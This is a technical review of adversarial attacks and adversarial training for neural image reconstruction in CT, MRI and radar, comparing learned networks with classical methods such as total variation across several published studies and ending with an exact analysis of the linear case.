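# Adversarial training for image reconstruction from physical measurements

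## Image reconstruction from measurements, and adversarial training for classifiers

Image reconstruction is the computation of an image from indirect measurements, such as those collected by magnetic resonance scanners, CT scanners and imaging radars. Engineers long derived reconstruction algorithms from the physics of the device. Since the 2010s, these algorithms have often included a neural network trained on pairs of measurements and images. The networks usually give better pictures than the older algorithms, but they raise a concern familiar from image classification, where a change to the input that is too small to see can make a network give a wrong answer. The most widely studied remedy for classifiers is adversarial training, in which the network trains on the worst small changes that a search algorithm can find. By 2020, researchers had begun to try it on reconstruction networks.

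### From image to measurements

Let x be the image, written as a list of pixel values. The forward operator A is the mathematical description of how a device turns an image into measurements, and the measurements are

y = Ax + noise.

Recovering x from y is the inverse problem, and any function f that does it, classical or learned, is a reconstruction map. In the standard models of the devices below, A is linear, so each measurement is a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights that depend on the device.

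In computed tomography (CT), each measurement gives the total X-ray absorption along one straight line through the body, so it depends only on the pixels on that line. The scanner measures along many lines at different angles and offsets. Using fewer lines exposes the patient to less radiation. *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems* (Schönlieb and Shumaylov, 2025) describes the data in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) as essentially samples of the image's Fourier transform. Each sample gives the strength and position of one wave pattern, coarse or fine, and the image is the sum of all the patterns. Collecting every sample takes a long time in an uncomfortable machine, so accelerated scans skip many of them.

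A radar antenna sends out a signal of steadily rising frequency, and every point of the scene returns a copy of it, delayed by the travel time there and back. *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks* (Dorje, Madden and colleagues, 2026) derives the linear model for the close-range scanners that airports use on passengers. The measurement at one antenna position is a sum over all points of the scene, with each point's reflectivity multiplied by a complex weight. The weight's angle encodes the distance to the point, and its magnitude falls with the square of that distance. One position is not enough to locate the source of an echo, so the antenna moves and measures again, 31,250 times over a 25-centimetre square in the paper's test bed. This technique is called synthetic aperture radar. Satellites use it from orbit and produce so much raw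 data that engineers would like to collect less. *Diffusion Meets Unrolling* (Pappas, Austin and colleagues, 2026) shows that when half of the antenna positions are missing, the standard algorithm turns a satellite scene into a blurred image overlaid with false copies of its own structures.

### What the operator shrinks and what it loses

A two-pixel example shows why inverse problems are hard. Suppose a device leaves the first pixel unchanged and shrinks the second to a tenth of its value, so its operator is diag(1, 0.1). If the true image is (3, 2), the noiseless measurements are (3, 0.2), and dividing the second by 0.1 recovers the image exactly. If the second measurement has noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the division also multiplies that noise by ten. The error in the second pixel then has a standard deviation of 2, as large as the pixel's true value.

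Such an operator is ill-conditioned, meaning it shrinks some image changes so strongly that undoing the shrinkage magnifies noise. Its singular values, the factors by which it scales its input along its principal directions, are 1 and 0.1, so its condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest, is 10.

Replacing the 0.1 with 0 causes a different problem. The images (3, 2) and (3, 7) both give the measurements (3, 0), so no algorithm can determine from the measurements which image produced them. The null space of A is the set of image changes that leave the measurements unchanged, which here are the changes to the second pixel alone.

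CT over all angles mainly shrinks fine patterns. Schönlieb and Shumaylov derive that the singular value for a wave pattern is inversely proportional to the square root of its spatial frequency, so a pattern a hundred times finer is measured ten times more weakly. In the simplest model of an accelerated MRI scan, the scanner either measures a Fourier sample faithfully or skips it, so the singular values are 1 and 0 and the difficulty comes entirely from the null space.

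How much a null space affects reconstruction depends on what else is known about the image. In *A Stability Benchmark of Generative Regularizers for Inverse Problems*, Denker, Hertrich and Neumayer (2026) classify inverse problems on this basis. Low-dose CT from all angles is ill-conditioned, and the remedy is less noise. Accelerated MRI and CT from few but well-spread angles have a null space, but they call these problems identifiable because usually only one realistic image fits the data. When CT measurements cover only a limited range of angles, several quite different realistic images fit the data, no matter how low the noise is.

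### Classical methods and their prior knowledge

Classical methods compensate by adding prior knowledge about images, and filtered inversion adds the least. The standard CT algorithm, filtered back-projection, first multiplies every wave pattern in the measured projections by its frequency, to undo the scanner's shrinkage of high-frequency patterns. It then smears each filtered measurement back along its line. Practical versions weaken the filter at the highest frequencies, on the assumption that the measurements there are mostly noise.

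Tikhonov regularisation, which dates from the 1960s, reaches a similar result by optimisation. It picks the image that minimises ‖Ax − y‖² + α‖x‖², where the first term penalises disagreement with the measurements, the second penalises large pixel values, and α sets the balance. In the two-pixel example with α = 0.01, it multiplies the second measurement by 0.1/(0.1² + 0.01) = 5, where exact inversion multiplies it by 10. At the noise level above, the average squared error of the second pixel falls from 4 to 2. Without noise, however, exact inversion makes no error, while Tikhonov returns 1 for a pixel whose true value is 2. More generally, Auras, Gandikota and colleagues (2024) explain in *Robustness and Exploration of Variational and Machine Learning Approaches to Inverse Problems* that, on an ill-conditioned problem, a reconstruction map with a fixed, small limit on how far it magnifies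 changes in its input cannot reproduce the true image accurately.

Total variation penalises the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A sharp jump adds no more to this sum than a gentle slope of the same height, so the method removes small ripples and keeps edges. Squared differences, a common Tikhonov penalty, would blur those edges. If an image consists of a few nearly uniform regions, total variation can recover it almost perfectly from far fewer measurements than pixels.

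The prior alone determines the component of the reconstruction in the operator's null space. For example, suppose the operator is diag(1, 0), the measurements are (3, 0), and the true value of the second pixel is 2. A Tikhonov penalty on pixel magnitudes sets the second pixel to 0, while a total variation penalty sets it to 3 to match its neighbour.

### Three learned designs

Hand-designed penalties describe real images poorly. Both penalties above are convex, and Auras and colleagues point out that under any convex penalty, a murky average of several photographs counts as at least as natural as the least natural of them. Learning from data avoids this limit, and most learned methods follow one of three designs.

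In the simplest approach, a classical formula produces a crude image with streaks or false copies, and a network learns from many pairs of crude and good images to remove these artefacts. The usual choice is a U-Net, a convolutional network that processes the image at several scales. According to *Efficient Unrolled Networks for Large-Scale 3D Inverse Problems* (2026), this design works well on very large images because it can train on small patches. Nothing in the basic version forces the cleaned image to agree with the measurements, so some researchers let the network change only the null-space part of the image, which does not affect the measurements.

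An unrolled network includes the physics of the measurement by using the forward operator A in its layers. It is based on an iterative algorithm such as gradient descent on ‖Ax − y‖². Each step of the algorithm simulates the measurements that the current image would produce, compares them with y, and maps the difference back to image space to correct the image. Engineers fix the number of steps, typically at twenty or fewer, add a small trainable network to each step, and train all the steps together. Schönlieb and Shumaylov note that the reconstruction gets worse when the network is run for more steps than it had in training.

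A generative prior learns what images look like without using measurements. Diffusion models are currently the most popular kind. In training, noise is added to good images and a network learns to predict that noise. The network can then produce a new image of the same sort by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. To reconstruct an image, the algorithm adds corrections between these steps that bring the image closer to agreement with y. One prior can thus serve many scanners, whereas an unrolled network is specific to the problem it was trained on. However, diffusion priors usually have a higher squared error than unrolled networks, and *Efficient Unrolled Networks for Large-Scale 3D Inverse Problems* also describes them as prone to instabilities. The two designs can be combined. Pappas and colleagues give a diffusion model the crude radar image as an extra input, which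 ties the model to one pattern of missing antenna positions. Between the diffusion steps, they run small unrolled networks that favour the few very bright echoes typical of radar scenes.

This learned knowledge can produce misleading images. In a limited-angle CT example from Schönlieb and Shumaylov, a learned network reconstructed structures that were not in the object, although it scored better than the alternatives on the usual measures of image quality. Researchers call this a hallucination, meaning that the reconstructed image contains a plausible structure that is absent from the object or loses one that is present.

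### Adversarial training of classifiers

A classifier g takes an image x and returns a label. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss L(g(x), c), which grows as the answer moves away from the correct label c, on average over the training images. Adversarial training, in the form that Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave it, adjusts the weights to lower a different average:

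E [ max over ‖e‖ ≤ ε of L(g(x + e), c) ].

Here E is the average over images and their labels, e is a perturbation of the image, and the perturbation budget ε is the largest size e may have. For classifiers, size usually means the largest change to any single pixel. This is a min-max problem, which Raj, Bresler and Li (2020), in *Improving Robustness of Deep-Learning-Based Image Reconstruction*, describe as a game between an attacker, who performs the inner maximisation, and the network, which performs the outer minimisation over its weights.

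For a deep network the inner maximum has no formula, so training has to search for it. The usual search is projected gradient ascent. It begins with no perturbation or a random one inside the budget. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it raises the loss, and it moves every pixel a small step s in the harmful direction. Any pixel that has now moved by more than ε goes back to the limit, and the search repeats:

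e ← clip( e + s · sign(∇ₑ L(g(x + e), c)), −ε, ε ).

The loss surface has many local peaks, so careful attackers restart the search from several random points. Even then, they may miss the worst perturbation, so withstanding the attack is evidence that a network is robust but doesn't guarantee it.

The fast gradient method, introduced by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step of full size: e = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(g(x), c)). If the loss were linear in the input, this step would maximize it exactly within the budget. With a gradient of (2, −0.5) and a budget of 0.1 per pixel, the perturbation is (0.1, −0.1) and the predicted rise in the loss is 0.25, the largest possible within the budget. A single step is a weaker attack than a multi-step search but takes much less computation. A ten-step search makes each round of training take about eleven times as much computation as usual, because every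 step needs its own forward and backward pass.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 models in RobustBench, the field's standard public leaderboard, with ordinary classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, the most robust model labels 93.6% of unaltered test images correctly. It still gets 75.28% right when AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, may change every pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes, the most robust model gets 78.80% right on unaltered images and 62.12% under attack, with changes limited to 4 levels. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 has risen from 44%, the figure that *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives for the original method of Madry and colleagues.

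Robust classifiers are much less accurate on unaltered images. The most robust CIFAR-10 model trails the best ordinary classifier by 5.9 points, and the most robust ImageNet model trails by 12.2. Part of that gap reflects weaker architectures. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related architecture, robust models across the whole leaderboard lose an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The newest robust models in Bunzel's comparison date from 2024, so the leaderboard may understate what is now possible. Accuracy on attacked images also seems to have a ceiling. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) puts it near 90% on CIFAR-10, because about a tenth of the attacked images have changed so much that the original label no longer fits them.

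### What changes when the output is an image

For reconstruction the natural loss is the squared distance between the reconstructed image and the true one. Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023), in *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering*, define the robust risk of a reconstruction map f as

R_ε(f) = E [ max over ‖e‖ ≤ ε of ‖f(y + e) − x‖² ],

the average, over images and their noise, of the largest squared error that any perturbation within the budget can cause. With ε = 0 this is the standard risk, the ordinary average squared error. Adversarial training of a reconstruction network minimises R_ε with the same kind of search. The budget here usually limits the total length of e, so each step follows the gradient itself and the projection shortens e whenever it grows longer than ε.

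The formula looks almost like the one for classifiers, but a classifier's robustness is the distance to its decision boundary, the surface in image space where its label changes, and a reconstruction map has no such boundary. Its output changes gradually as the perturbation grows. Krainovic and colleagues report, from earlier attack experiments, that in most imaging problems the squared error rises roughly in proportion to the perturbation's energy, its squared length. They conclude that geometric results about distances to boundaries do not carry over. Success is also harder to measure for reconstruction. For a classifier one counts wrong labels, as *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) observes, but a reconstructed scan can have a small total error and still be missing a lesion.

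In image reconstruction, a known physical process maps the object to the measurements that the network receives. Raj and colleagues show why it matters whether a perturbation is applied to the image or to the measurements. For diag(1, 0.1), with exact inversion as the reconstruction map, changing the second pixel of the image by 0.1 before measurement causes an error of 0.1, while changing the second measurement by 0.1 causes an error of 1. Attacks that alter the image before measurement therefore miss the errors that ill-conditioning magnifies. These errors can also occur without an attacker. If the real device differs slightly from the A that the engineers assumed, the measurements are off by that difference applied to x, which may be a signal that no image could produce under the assumed A. The small singular values of A also show the likely weak directions before training starts, whereas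 nothing comparable is known in advance about a photograph given to a classifier.

The biggest difference between the two tasks is missing data. A photograph normally contains the information a classifier needs to name its subject, and a perturbation disturbs that information. A scanner whose measurement operator A has a null space never collects part of the information about the image, so a reconstruction can be wrong even without a perturbation (ε = 0). Adversarial training changes the reconstruction method f but not A, so if A = diag(1, 0), it cannot reveal whether the second pixel was 2 or 7. Wherever realistic images differ in the null space, this loss of information alone sets a lower bound on the error of every reconstruction method.

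## Attack experiments on trained reconstruction networks

Small perturbations of the measurements can add to the reconstruction errors caused by missing data. To find out how large these added errors can get, researchers hold a trained network's weights fixed and search, usually by projected gradient ascent, for the perturbation that most damages one reconstruction. Since 2020, such experiments have given conflicting results on whether trained networks are more fragile than the classical methods they replace.

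### The first attacks

Huang, Würfl and colleagues (2018), in *Some Investigations on Robustness of Deep Learning in Limited Angle Tomography*, trained a U-Net to remove the artefacts that appear in CT images when the scanner covers only 120 degrees. The training data, 221 image slices from 17 patients, contained no noise. They placed an artificial lesion, 3 millimetres in radius, in another patient's scan, and the network reconstructed it clearly. When they added Poisson noise, the random variation in how many X-ray photons reach the detector, the lesion almost disappeared. They also found the patient's skin displaced by up to 1 centimetre in an image that looked free of artefacts. After retraining on noisy data, the network reconstructed the lesion again, slightly smoothed.

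The retrained network still failed under a deliberate attack. The team searched for a change to the crude input image that would make the output match the network's reconstruction of the same patient without the lesion. A heavy penalty kept the change very small at the lesion, which stayed visible in the input but vanished from the output. Changes elsewhere in the image could remove the lesion because each output pixel of a U-Net depends on a large area of the input.

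In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020) used three tests to examine six published networks, four for MRI and two for CT. In one test, an algorithm searches for a small image change r that makes f(y + Ar) differ as much as possible from f(y). For Deep MRI, a network for heart scans, a change invisible to the eye produced artefacts that a clinician would find hard to dismiss as unphysical. A larger change, still barely visible, made the reconstruction almost unrecognisable. AUTOMAP, which learns the whole map from measurements to image, gradually lost a small heart symbol that the team had drawn into a brain scan. Its output seemed to have only ordinary scanner noise, so a reader might not suspect anything worse. The CT network Med 50 was only moderately unstable, although the CT operator is harder to invert than the MRI one.

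In the next test, which involves no search, the team added small but clearly visible details to the image, such as playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT", and checked whether they survived reconstruction. The details disappeared from the output of Ell 50, a CT network trained only on pictures of ellipses, and one MRI network blurred them badly. Deep MRI reproduced them well, although its training images contained nothing similar. Networks that did well with tiny perturbations tended to do badly with added details, and vice versa.

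The last test varies the number of measurements. Classical methods normally improve with more data, but the two CT networks and one MRI network got worse when they received more samples than in training. Another MRI network stopped improving, and only Deep MRI kept improving as classical methods do. AUTOMAP cannot accept a different number of samples. Antun and colleagues infer that a hospital might need hundreds of networks to cover the scan settings it uses.

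As a control, Antun and colleagues gave the perturbed data to classical methods that assume a sparse image, meaning one that a few large coefficients can describe. These reconstructions hardly changed. The team concluded that the instability came from the networks, not the inverse problem, and that deep learning "typically yields unstable methods" for image reconstruction.

### Attacking the classical method too

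The perturbations in that control targeted the networks, so we learn little from them about the worst case for the classical methods. Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, attacked both networks and classical methods. For each test image x, they searched for the measurement perturbation e, with ‖e‖ ≤ ε, that maximises the error ‖f(Ax + e) − x‖. They measured the Euclidean norm of e as a percentage of that of Ax, and kept the worst result from several random starts.

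The search for an attack needs a gradient, which is hard to get for total variation because its output is the solution of a minimisation problem. Genzel and colleagues wrote the steps of an iterative solver as the layers of a network with no trainable parameters, and differentiated through them. They also tuned total variation to each noise level, an advantage the networks didn't have. The networks were trained with jittering (random Gaussian noise added to their measurements).

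The study covered more than 25 networks and took over two years of GPU time. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the image's norm, first without a perturbation and then under the largest attack. The unrolled network has a U-Net in each step. fastMRI is a public collection of knee and brain scans.

| Task | Largest budget | Total variation | U-Net | Unrolled network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
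| Step-shaped signals, random measurements | 6% | 0.0 → 17.2 | 2.5 → 18.3 | 0.5 → 16.4 |
| Handwritten digits, random measurements | 10% | 15.3 → 50.9 | 9.8 → 25.1 | 2.5 → 18.1 |
| Simulated MRI of ellipses | 8% | 0.4 → 20.7 | 2.9 → 20.4 | 1.5 → 19.0 |
| fastMRI knee images | 2.5% | 8.4 → 13.0 | 8.2 → 9.8 | 7.1 → 9.2 |

Step-shaped signals are the ideal case for total variation, but the unrolled network was more accurate even on these once the attack budget reached 0.5%. On the ellipses, it became more accurate at 1%. On real knees, where the assumption of nearly uniform regions fits poorly, the networks were better at every budget. In each task, at least one standard network withstood the larger attacks as well as total variation did, without any special defence. Genzel and colleagues do not claim this for every network.

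Under attack, total variation lost resolution and broke smooth areas into flat patches, while the networks kept producing sharp images. With the largest perturbations, the networks' images contained ellipses that were not in the original. When Genzel and colleagues fed the unrolled network's perturbed measurements to total variation, the same false ellipses appeared. They concluded that the attack had added the signal that real ellipses would produce to the measurements, so the network was reconstructing its input faithfully. Perturbations made for total variation had little effect on the networks.

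An unrolled network trained on noiseless digits suddenly produced very large errors at an attack budget of about 15%, while the same network trained with jittering did not. Genzel and colleagues connect this to the inverse crime, which is testing an algorithm on simulated data that fits the assumed forward operator exactly. Data from real scans can have the same flaw, because researchers often compute the target image from a complete scan and then delete some of its measurements to create the network's input. The noise of the complete scan is then in both the input and the target, so the pair fits y = Ax exactly and the network never trains on mismatched data.

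Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, also attacked each method separately, on ten fastMRI knee images with a quarter of the usual measurements. They compared a U-Net, an unrolled network called VarNet, a classical method that assumes sparsity in a wavelet basis, and ConvDecoder, an untrained network whose structure alone serves as the prior. To attack the classical method without unrolling it, they adjusted the image and the perturbation together, so that the image fit the perturbed data and kept the sparsity penalty low while moving away from the true image. They then ran the ordinary reconstruction on the perturbed data to measure the actual damage.

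All four methods suffered from perturbations made for them, with norms of up to 8% of the measurements' norm. A perturbation made for the U-Net had a mild effect on the classical method, as Antun and colleagues had found for their networks, but a perturbation made for the classical method also had a mild effect on the U-Net. ConvDecoder seemed slightly more robust than the others and VarNet slightly less, but Darestani and colleagues declined to rank the methods because the search for perturbations may have come closer to the worst case for some than for others.

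They also checked how well the methods reconstructed small details without an attack, using 22 knee images in which annotators had marked real abnormalities. VarNet reproduced the marked regions most accurately, followed by the U-Net, ConvDecoder and the classical method. The methods ranked in the same order on overall image quality.

### Low-dose CT, where the networks did worse

Gandikota, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024) also attacked the classical methods directly in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Low dose CT Recovery*, but got the opposite results. For total variation, they computed the gradient through all 500 solver steps. They limited the change to each measurement (the maximum norm) to 1%, 2.5% or 5% of the intensity range. They used 100 simulated low-dose chest scans, with 20 search steps and five random starts per scan.

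The table shows the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) before and after two kinds of attack at the 1% budget. PSNR is a logarithmic measure of squared error in decibels. Higher is better, and a fall of 20 dB means the root-mean-square error is ten times as large. The whole-image attack maximises the total change in the reconstruction. The local attack alters a small region around a lung nodule until a classifier changes its prediction of whether the nodule looks malignant.

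| Method | Whole image, whole-image attack | Nodule region, local attack |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered back-projection | 30.4 → 25.2 | 31.5 → 22.3 |
| Total variation | 31.6 → 25.2 | 31.8 → 22.7 |
| Filtered back-projection, then U-Net | 35.5 → 18.4 | 35.7 → 19.4 |
| iRadonMap (fully learned) | 33.9 → 18.0 | 34.1 → 18.9 |
| Learned gradient descent (unrolled) | 34.6 → 21.1 | 34.9 → 22.0 |
| Learned primal-dual (unrolled) | 35.7 → 9.5 | 36.0 → 18.3 |

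Every network beat the classical methods on clean data but did worse than them under the whole-image attack. Total variation's error roughly doubled, while the error of the learned primal-dual network, the most accurate on clean data, grew about twentyfold. Gandikota and colleagues also divided the change in each output by the size of the perturbation that caused it. The largest ratio they found was 143 for the primal-dual network, 30 for learned gradient descent and 17 for total variation. Each ratio is a lower bound on the method's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input.

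At the 5% budget, the primal-dual network's images had a PSNR of only 0.4 dB against the truth, so they showed almost nothing of the patient. Yet measurements simulated from these images matched the perturbed input at 28.7 dB, close to the 30.0 dB for total variation. The errors must therefore lie mostly in image changes that the scanner barely records. Including the forward operator in the layers of an unrolled network does not remove this weakness, because comparing an image with the measurements cannot reveal an error that hardly changes them.

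The local attack succeeded on every image with every method, including both classical ones. Gandikota and colleagues guided it with an adversarially trained classifier, since an ordinary classifier's output would change without any visible change in the nodule. Outside the target region, the PSNR of the total variation reconstructions fell by only 0.05 dB. The changes to the measurements were tiny, at about 55 dB, and the altered images fitted the original data nearly as well as the unaltered ones. Gandikota and colleagues attribute this to the inverse problem itself, in which several medically different images can correspond to nearly the same measurements. They suggest that doctors could use the attack to see which other diagnoses are consistent with the data.

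### Drawing a false line into an MRI scan

In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (February 2026), Buğday, Saeys and Peck set out to make a network add a chosen detail. They drew a short white line in the centre of the network's normal reconstruction f(y) and used the result as a target image t. They then searched for the perturbation e that minimises

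‖m ⊙ (f(y + e) − t)‖² / ‖m‖₁ + ‖(1 − m) ⊙ (f(y + e) − f(y))‖² / ‖1 − m‖₁.

The mask m equals 1 on the pixels around the line and 0 elsewhere, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and the denominators are the numbers of pixels in the two regions. The first term pulls the marked region towards the line, and the second keeps the rest of the image as it was. The search took 150 steps of size 10⁻⁷, kept the perturbation within 10⁻⁶ in the maximum norm, and changed only the real part of each complex measurement.

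The team attacked pretrained U-Net and VarNet models on fastMRI data. To see how visible the perturbation was at the input, they applied a plain inverse Fourier transform to the original and perturbed measurements and compared the two images. They also compared each network's outputs with and without the perturbation. Besides PSNR, they used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns and equals 1 for identical images.

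| Network and data | Input PSNR | Output PSNR | Input SSIM | Output SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, single-coil knee | 55.6 | 34.2 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| U-Net, multi-coil knee | 50.4 | 28.5 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| U-Net, multi-coil brain | 61.7 | 26.0 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| VarNet, multi-coil knee | 50.7 | 31.7 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| VarNet, multi-coil brain | 60.1 | 41.7 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The inputs were visually indistinguishable, while the outputs differed clearly in most cases. The attack was less precise than its design suggests, because in many images the distortion spread far beyond the line. Knee joints changed shape, and brain scans gained structures that looked like extra folds. Buğday and colleagues take the final value of the search objective, usually 10⁻⁸ or less, as a sign of success. But the objective is a squared difference in the units of the image, so its absolute size means little, and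 such small values are hard to reconcile with outputs that changed this much.

Buğday and colleagues also checked whether a hospital could detect the false detail. A hospital has no true image to compare with, but it can compare the network's image with a total variation reconstruction from the same measurements. They computed PSNR, SSIM and a normalised error between the two reconstructions, for clean and for attacked data. The distributions for clean and attacked data overlapped almost entirely, except for the SSIM of the U-Net on brain scans, where the overlap was still too large for reliable detection.

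A likely reason is that the two reconstructions already differ everywhere on clean data, so a short line adds little to the total difference. Suppose a false line covers one pixel in a thousand and raises each by the image's root-mean-square brightness. The line's relative error is then √0.001, or about 3%. On the clean fastMRI knees of Genzel and colleagues, total variation alone had an error of 8.4%, which the line would raise to only about 9%. The team did not train a network to detect the perturbations, because attackers in other fields have quickly learned to evade such detectors.

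### Why the results differ

Part of the dispute disappears when the classical method is tested with perturbations computed for it. Antun and colleagues and Buğday and colleagues did not run this test, and the three studies that did all found substantial damage. A perturbation made for a network is a weak test of any other method. In data from Gandikota and colleagues, at the 2.5% budget, the perturbation made for the primal-dual network lowered the PSNR of total variation from 31.6 to 26.5 dB, while the one made for total variation itself lowered it to 18.3 dB.

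This is compatible with the proofs that total variation is stable. For images with few sharp changes and suitable forward operators, those proofs guarantee an error of at most a constant times the length of the perturbation. The error can still be several times as large as the perturbation, as with the step-shaped signals of Genzel and colleagues, where a 1% attack caused a 3.4% error.

Gandikota and colleagues attacked the baseline too and still found the networks more fragile. Adding noise during training (jittering), the remedy that Genzel and colleagues propose, clearly helped in their comparison, but it doesn't protect every network. Gandikota and colleagues' networks had trained on Poisson noise. Without an attack, their reconstructions matched the noisy measurements at about 36.5 dB, which suggests random noise of around 1.5% of the intensity range. The smallest attack could change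 each measurement by at most 1%, yet it ruined the images. The retrained network of Huang and colleagues and AUTOMAP had also trained with noise, and both failed.

Robustness also depends on the forward operator. In their main MRI experiments, Genzel and colleagues kept measurements along lines through the centre of Fourier space, spread over all directions. When they switched to the original fastMRI pattern of parallel lines, both total variation and the network became more vulnerable and showed line-shaped artefacts, even though the pattern retained more data (23% against 17%). Darestani and colleagues also used parallel lines, which may be why they found all methods sensitive. For the low-dose CT scans, where the main difficulty is ill-conditioning, perturbations made for total variation damaged the networks even more than total variation itself. In the MRI experiments of Genzel and colleagues,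 such perturbations had little effect on the networks. The CT attacks plausibly transferred because any sharp CT reconstruction has to magnify the same weakly measured patterns, so an attack on those patterns hurts every method.

Differences in norm and budget explain less than they seem to. A maximum-norm budget limits each measurement separately, so with 10,000 measurements and a limit of 0.01, the Euclidean length of the perturbation can reach 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. A Euclidean budget of 1 allows all of these perturbations and more, so an attack with that budget can do at least as much harm. The budget of 10⁻⁶ used by Buğday and colleagues is in the units of the data, not a millionth of the signal. Their perturbations changed the simple inverse-Fourier images by about 1 to 2%, within the range that Genzel and colleagues tested on knee data.

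Attacks of similar size had very different effects. The knee reconstructions of Buğday and colleagues changed by 17 to 42% on average, while the error of Genzel and colleagues' networks rose by only about two percentage points. Buğday and colleagues used pretrained networks, whereas Genzel and colleagues trained theirs with jittering and used a more favourable sampling pattern. Either difference could explain the gap. None of these studies separates the two, which would require attacking copies of one network trained with and without jittering, using each sampling pattern.

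The studies measure different kinds of harm. Genzel and colleagues compare total errors and acknowledge that this measure can miss small visual changes. A local attack hardly affects the total error, but in low-dose CT it changed the classifier's output for both networks and classical methods. Genzel and colleagues also applied a digit classifier to their reconstructions. For every method, including total variation, they found perturbations that left a 9 readable to a person but made the classifier misread it.

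### What an attack can and cannot establish

An attack may not find the worst perturbation, so the squared error it causes, averaged over images, is only a lower bound on the robust risk. A network that withstands an attack may therefore still fail under another perturbation.

The perturbations an attack finds can be considerably less harmful than the worst case. Gandikota and colleagues also computed universal perturbations, where a single perturbation has to work for all 100 scans. At the same 1% budget, a universal perturbation cannot do more harm than the worst perturbation for each scan. Yet it lowered the PSNR of total variation to 22.9 dB, while separate searches for each scan only reached 25.2 dB. The universal perturbation also did more harm for the other five methods. The separate searches had evidently missed the worst case, since each took only 20 steps, while the universal search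 passed through the data 500 times.

This makes rankings fragile, especially between networks and classical methods. An attack on total variation has to differentiate through a long iterative solver, and Genzel and colleagues had to shorten theirs to fit the available time and memory. If the shortened solver gives poor gradients, the search finds weaker perturbations and total variation looks more robust than it is. In their study, the networks would then compare better with total variation than the results show, but in the CT study a weak attack would exaggerate total variation's lead. Genzel and colleagues have some evidence that their search was effective, since it exposed the sudden failure of the network trained without noise.

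Attacks also don't measure how often such failures occur in practice. Buğday and colleagues suggest that ordinary noise could produce similar hallucinations, but they tested only perturbations found by a search. A random perturbation rarely points in a harmful direction. The simulated MRI scans of ellipses have 10,941 complex measurements, or 21,882 real numbers, so a random perturbation typically has only about 1/√21,882, or 0.7%, of its length along any one fixed direction. In this task, the unrolled network's error was 2.5% under random noise at 8% of the signal and 2.8% under an attack at only 0.5%.

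Antun and colleagues argue that harmful perturbations are not necessarily rare. They took a perturbation that had fooled Deep MRI and added random noise with a quarter of its norm, and the same artefact appeared. There must therefore be a neighbourhood of harmful perturbations around the original, so their probability is above zero. But because the experiment started from a harmful perturbation, it does not show how likely random noise is to produce one. Antun and colleagues expect that probability to be hard to estimate, because real disturbances combine random noise with patient movement, anatomical differences and equipment faults.

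## Exact analysis of the linear case

A linear reconstruction map multiplies the measurements by a fixed matrix B, so f(y) = By, and a formula gives its worst perturbation without a search. In some settings, a formula also gives the map that adversarial training would ideally find. Filtered back-projection and Tikhonov regularisation with a fixed weight are both linear. Neural networks are not, but the linear case shows what adversarial training gives up for robustness and when training with random noise would have the same effect.

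Along each principal direction i of A, A multiplies the image's component by the singular value s_i, and B then multiplies the result by an amplification factor b_i. The reconstructed component is s_i b_i times the original, so the two are equal if b_i = 1/s_i. A perturbation of the measurements enters after A, so only b_i multiplies it. A large b_i therefore preserves a weakly measured component but also magnifies any perturbation in the same direction.

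### Perturbing the measurements, not the image

The two-pixel example showed that perturbing the image instead of the measurements hides the errors that ill-conditioning magnifies. Raj and colleagues therefore argue that both attacks and training should perturb the measurements. They add that changing the image by r changes the measurements by Ar, and that some measurement errors cannot be written as Ar for any r.

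Such errors can occur when a device takes redundant measurements. Suppose a scanner measures the same line twice, from opposite ends. Any change to the image alters both readings equally, so no r can raise one by 0.1 and lower the other by 0.1. A faulty detector can, and the resulting perturbation lies outside the range of A.

However, a reconstruction map that suppresses a measurement perturbation also suppresses any real signal that changes the measurements in the same way. For A = diag(1, 0.1), a perturbation of 0.2 in the second measurement changes the data by the same amount as a real change of 2 in the second pixel, so no reconstruction map can tell the two apart from the measurements alone.

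### A cap on the amplification factors

Raj and colleagues solved adversarial training exactly for a linear map, with this objective:

min over B, max over ‖e‖ ≤ ε of E [ ‖BAx − x‖² + λ‖B(Ax + e) − x‖² ].

The first term is the error on clean measurements, the second is the error on perturbed ones, and λ sets the weight of the second. The theorem assumes that the measurements have no random noise and that the perturbation e is the same for all images. It also assumes that each pixel has mean 0 and variance 1 over the images, and that different pixels are uncorrelated.

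This last assumption makes the problem solvable. Expanding the second term gives the clean error, the squared length of Be, and a cross term that multiplies Be by the reconstruction error of each image. Since e is the same for every image and the images average zero, the cross term averages zero too. Up to a constant for the null space, the rest is

(1 + λ) Σ (1 − s_i b_i)² + λ ε² (max b_i)².

The largest factor appears alone in the second term because the attacker does best by spending the whole budget on the direction with the most amplification. Reducing any other factor would cost accuracy and gain nothing. The optimal map therefore inverts the well-measured directions exactly, with b_i = 1/s_i, and puts a cap on the rest. The m weakest directions all get the same factor,

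q = Σ s_i / (Σ s_i² + λε²/(1 + λ)),

where both sums run over those m directions, and m is the number of directions whose exact factor 1/s_i would exceed the cap.

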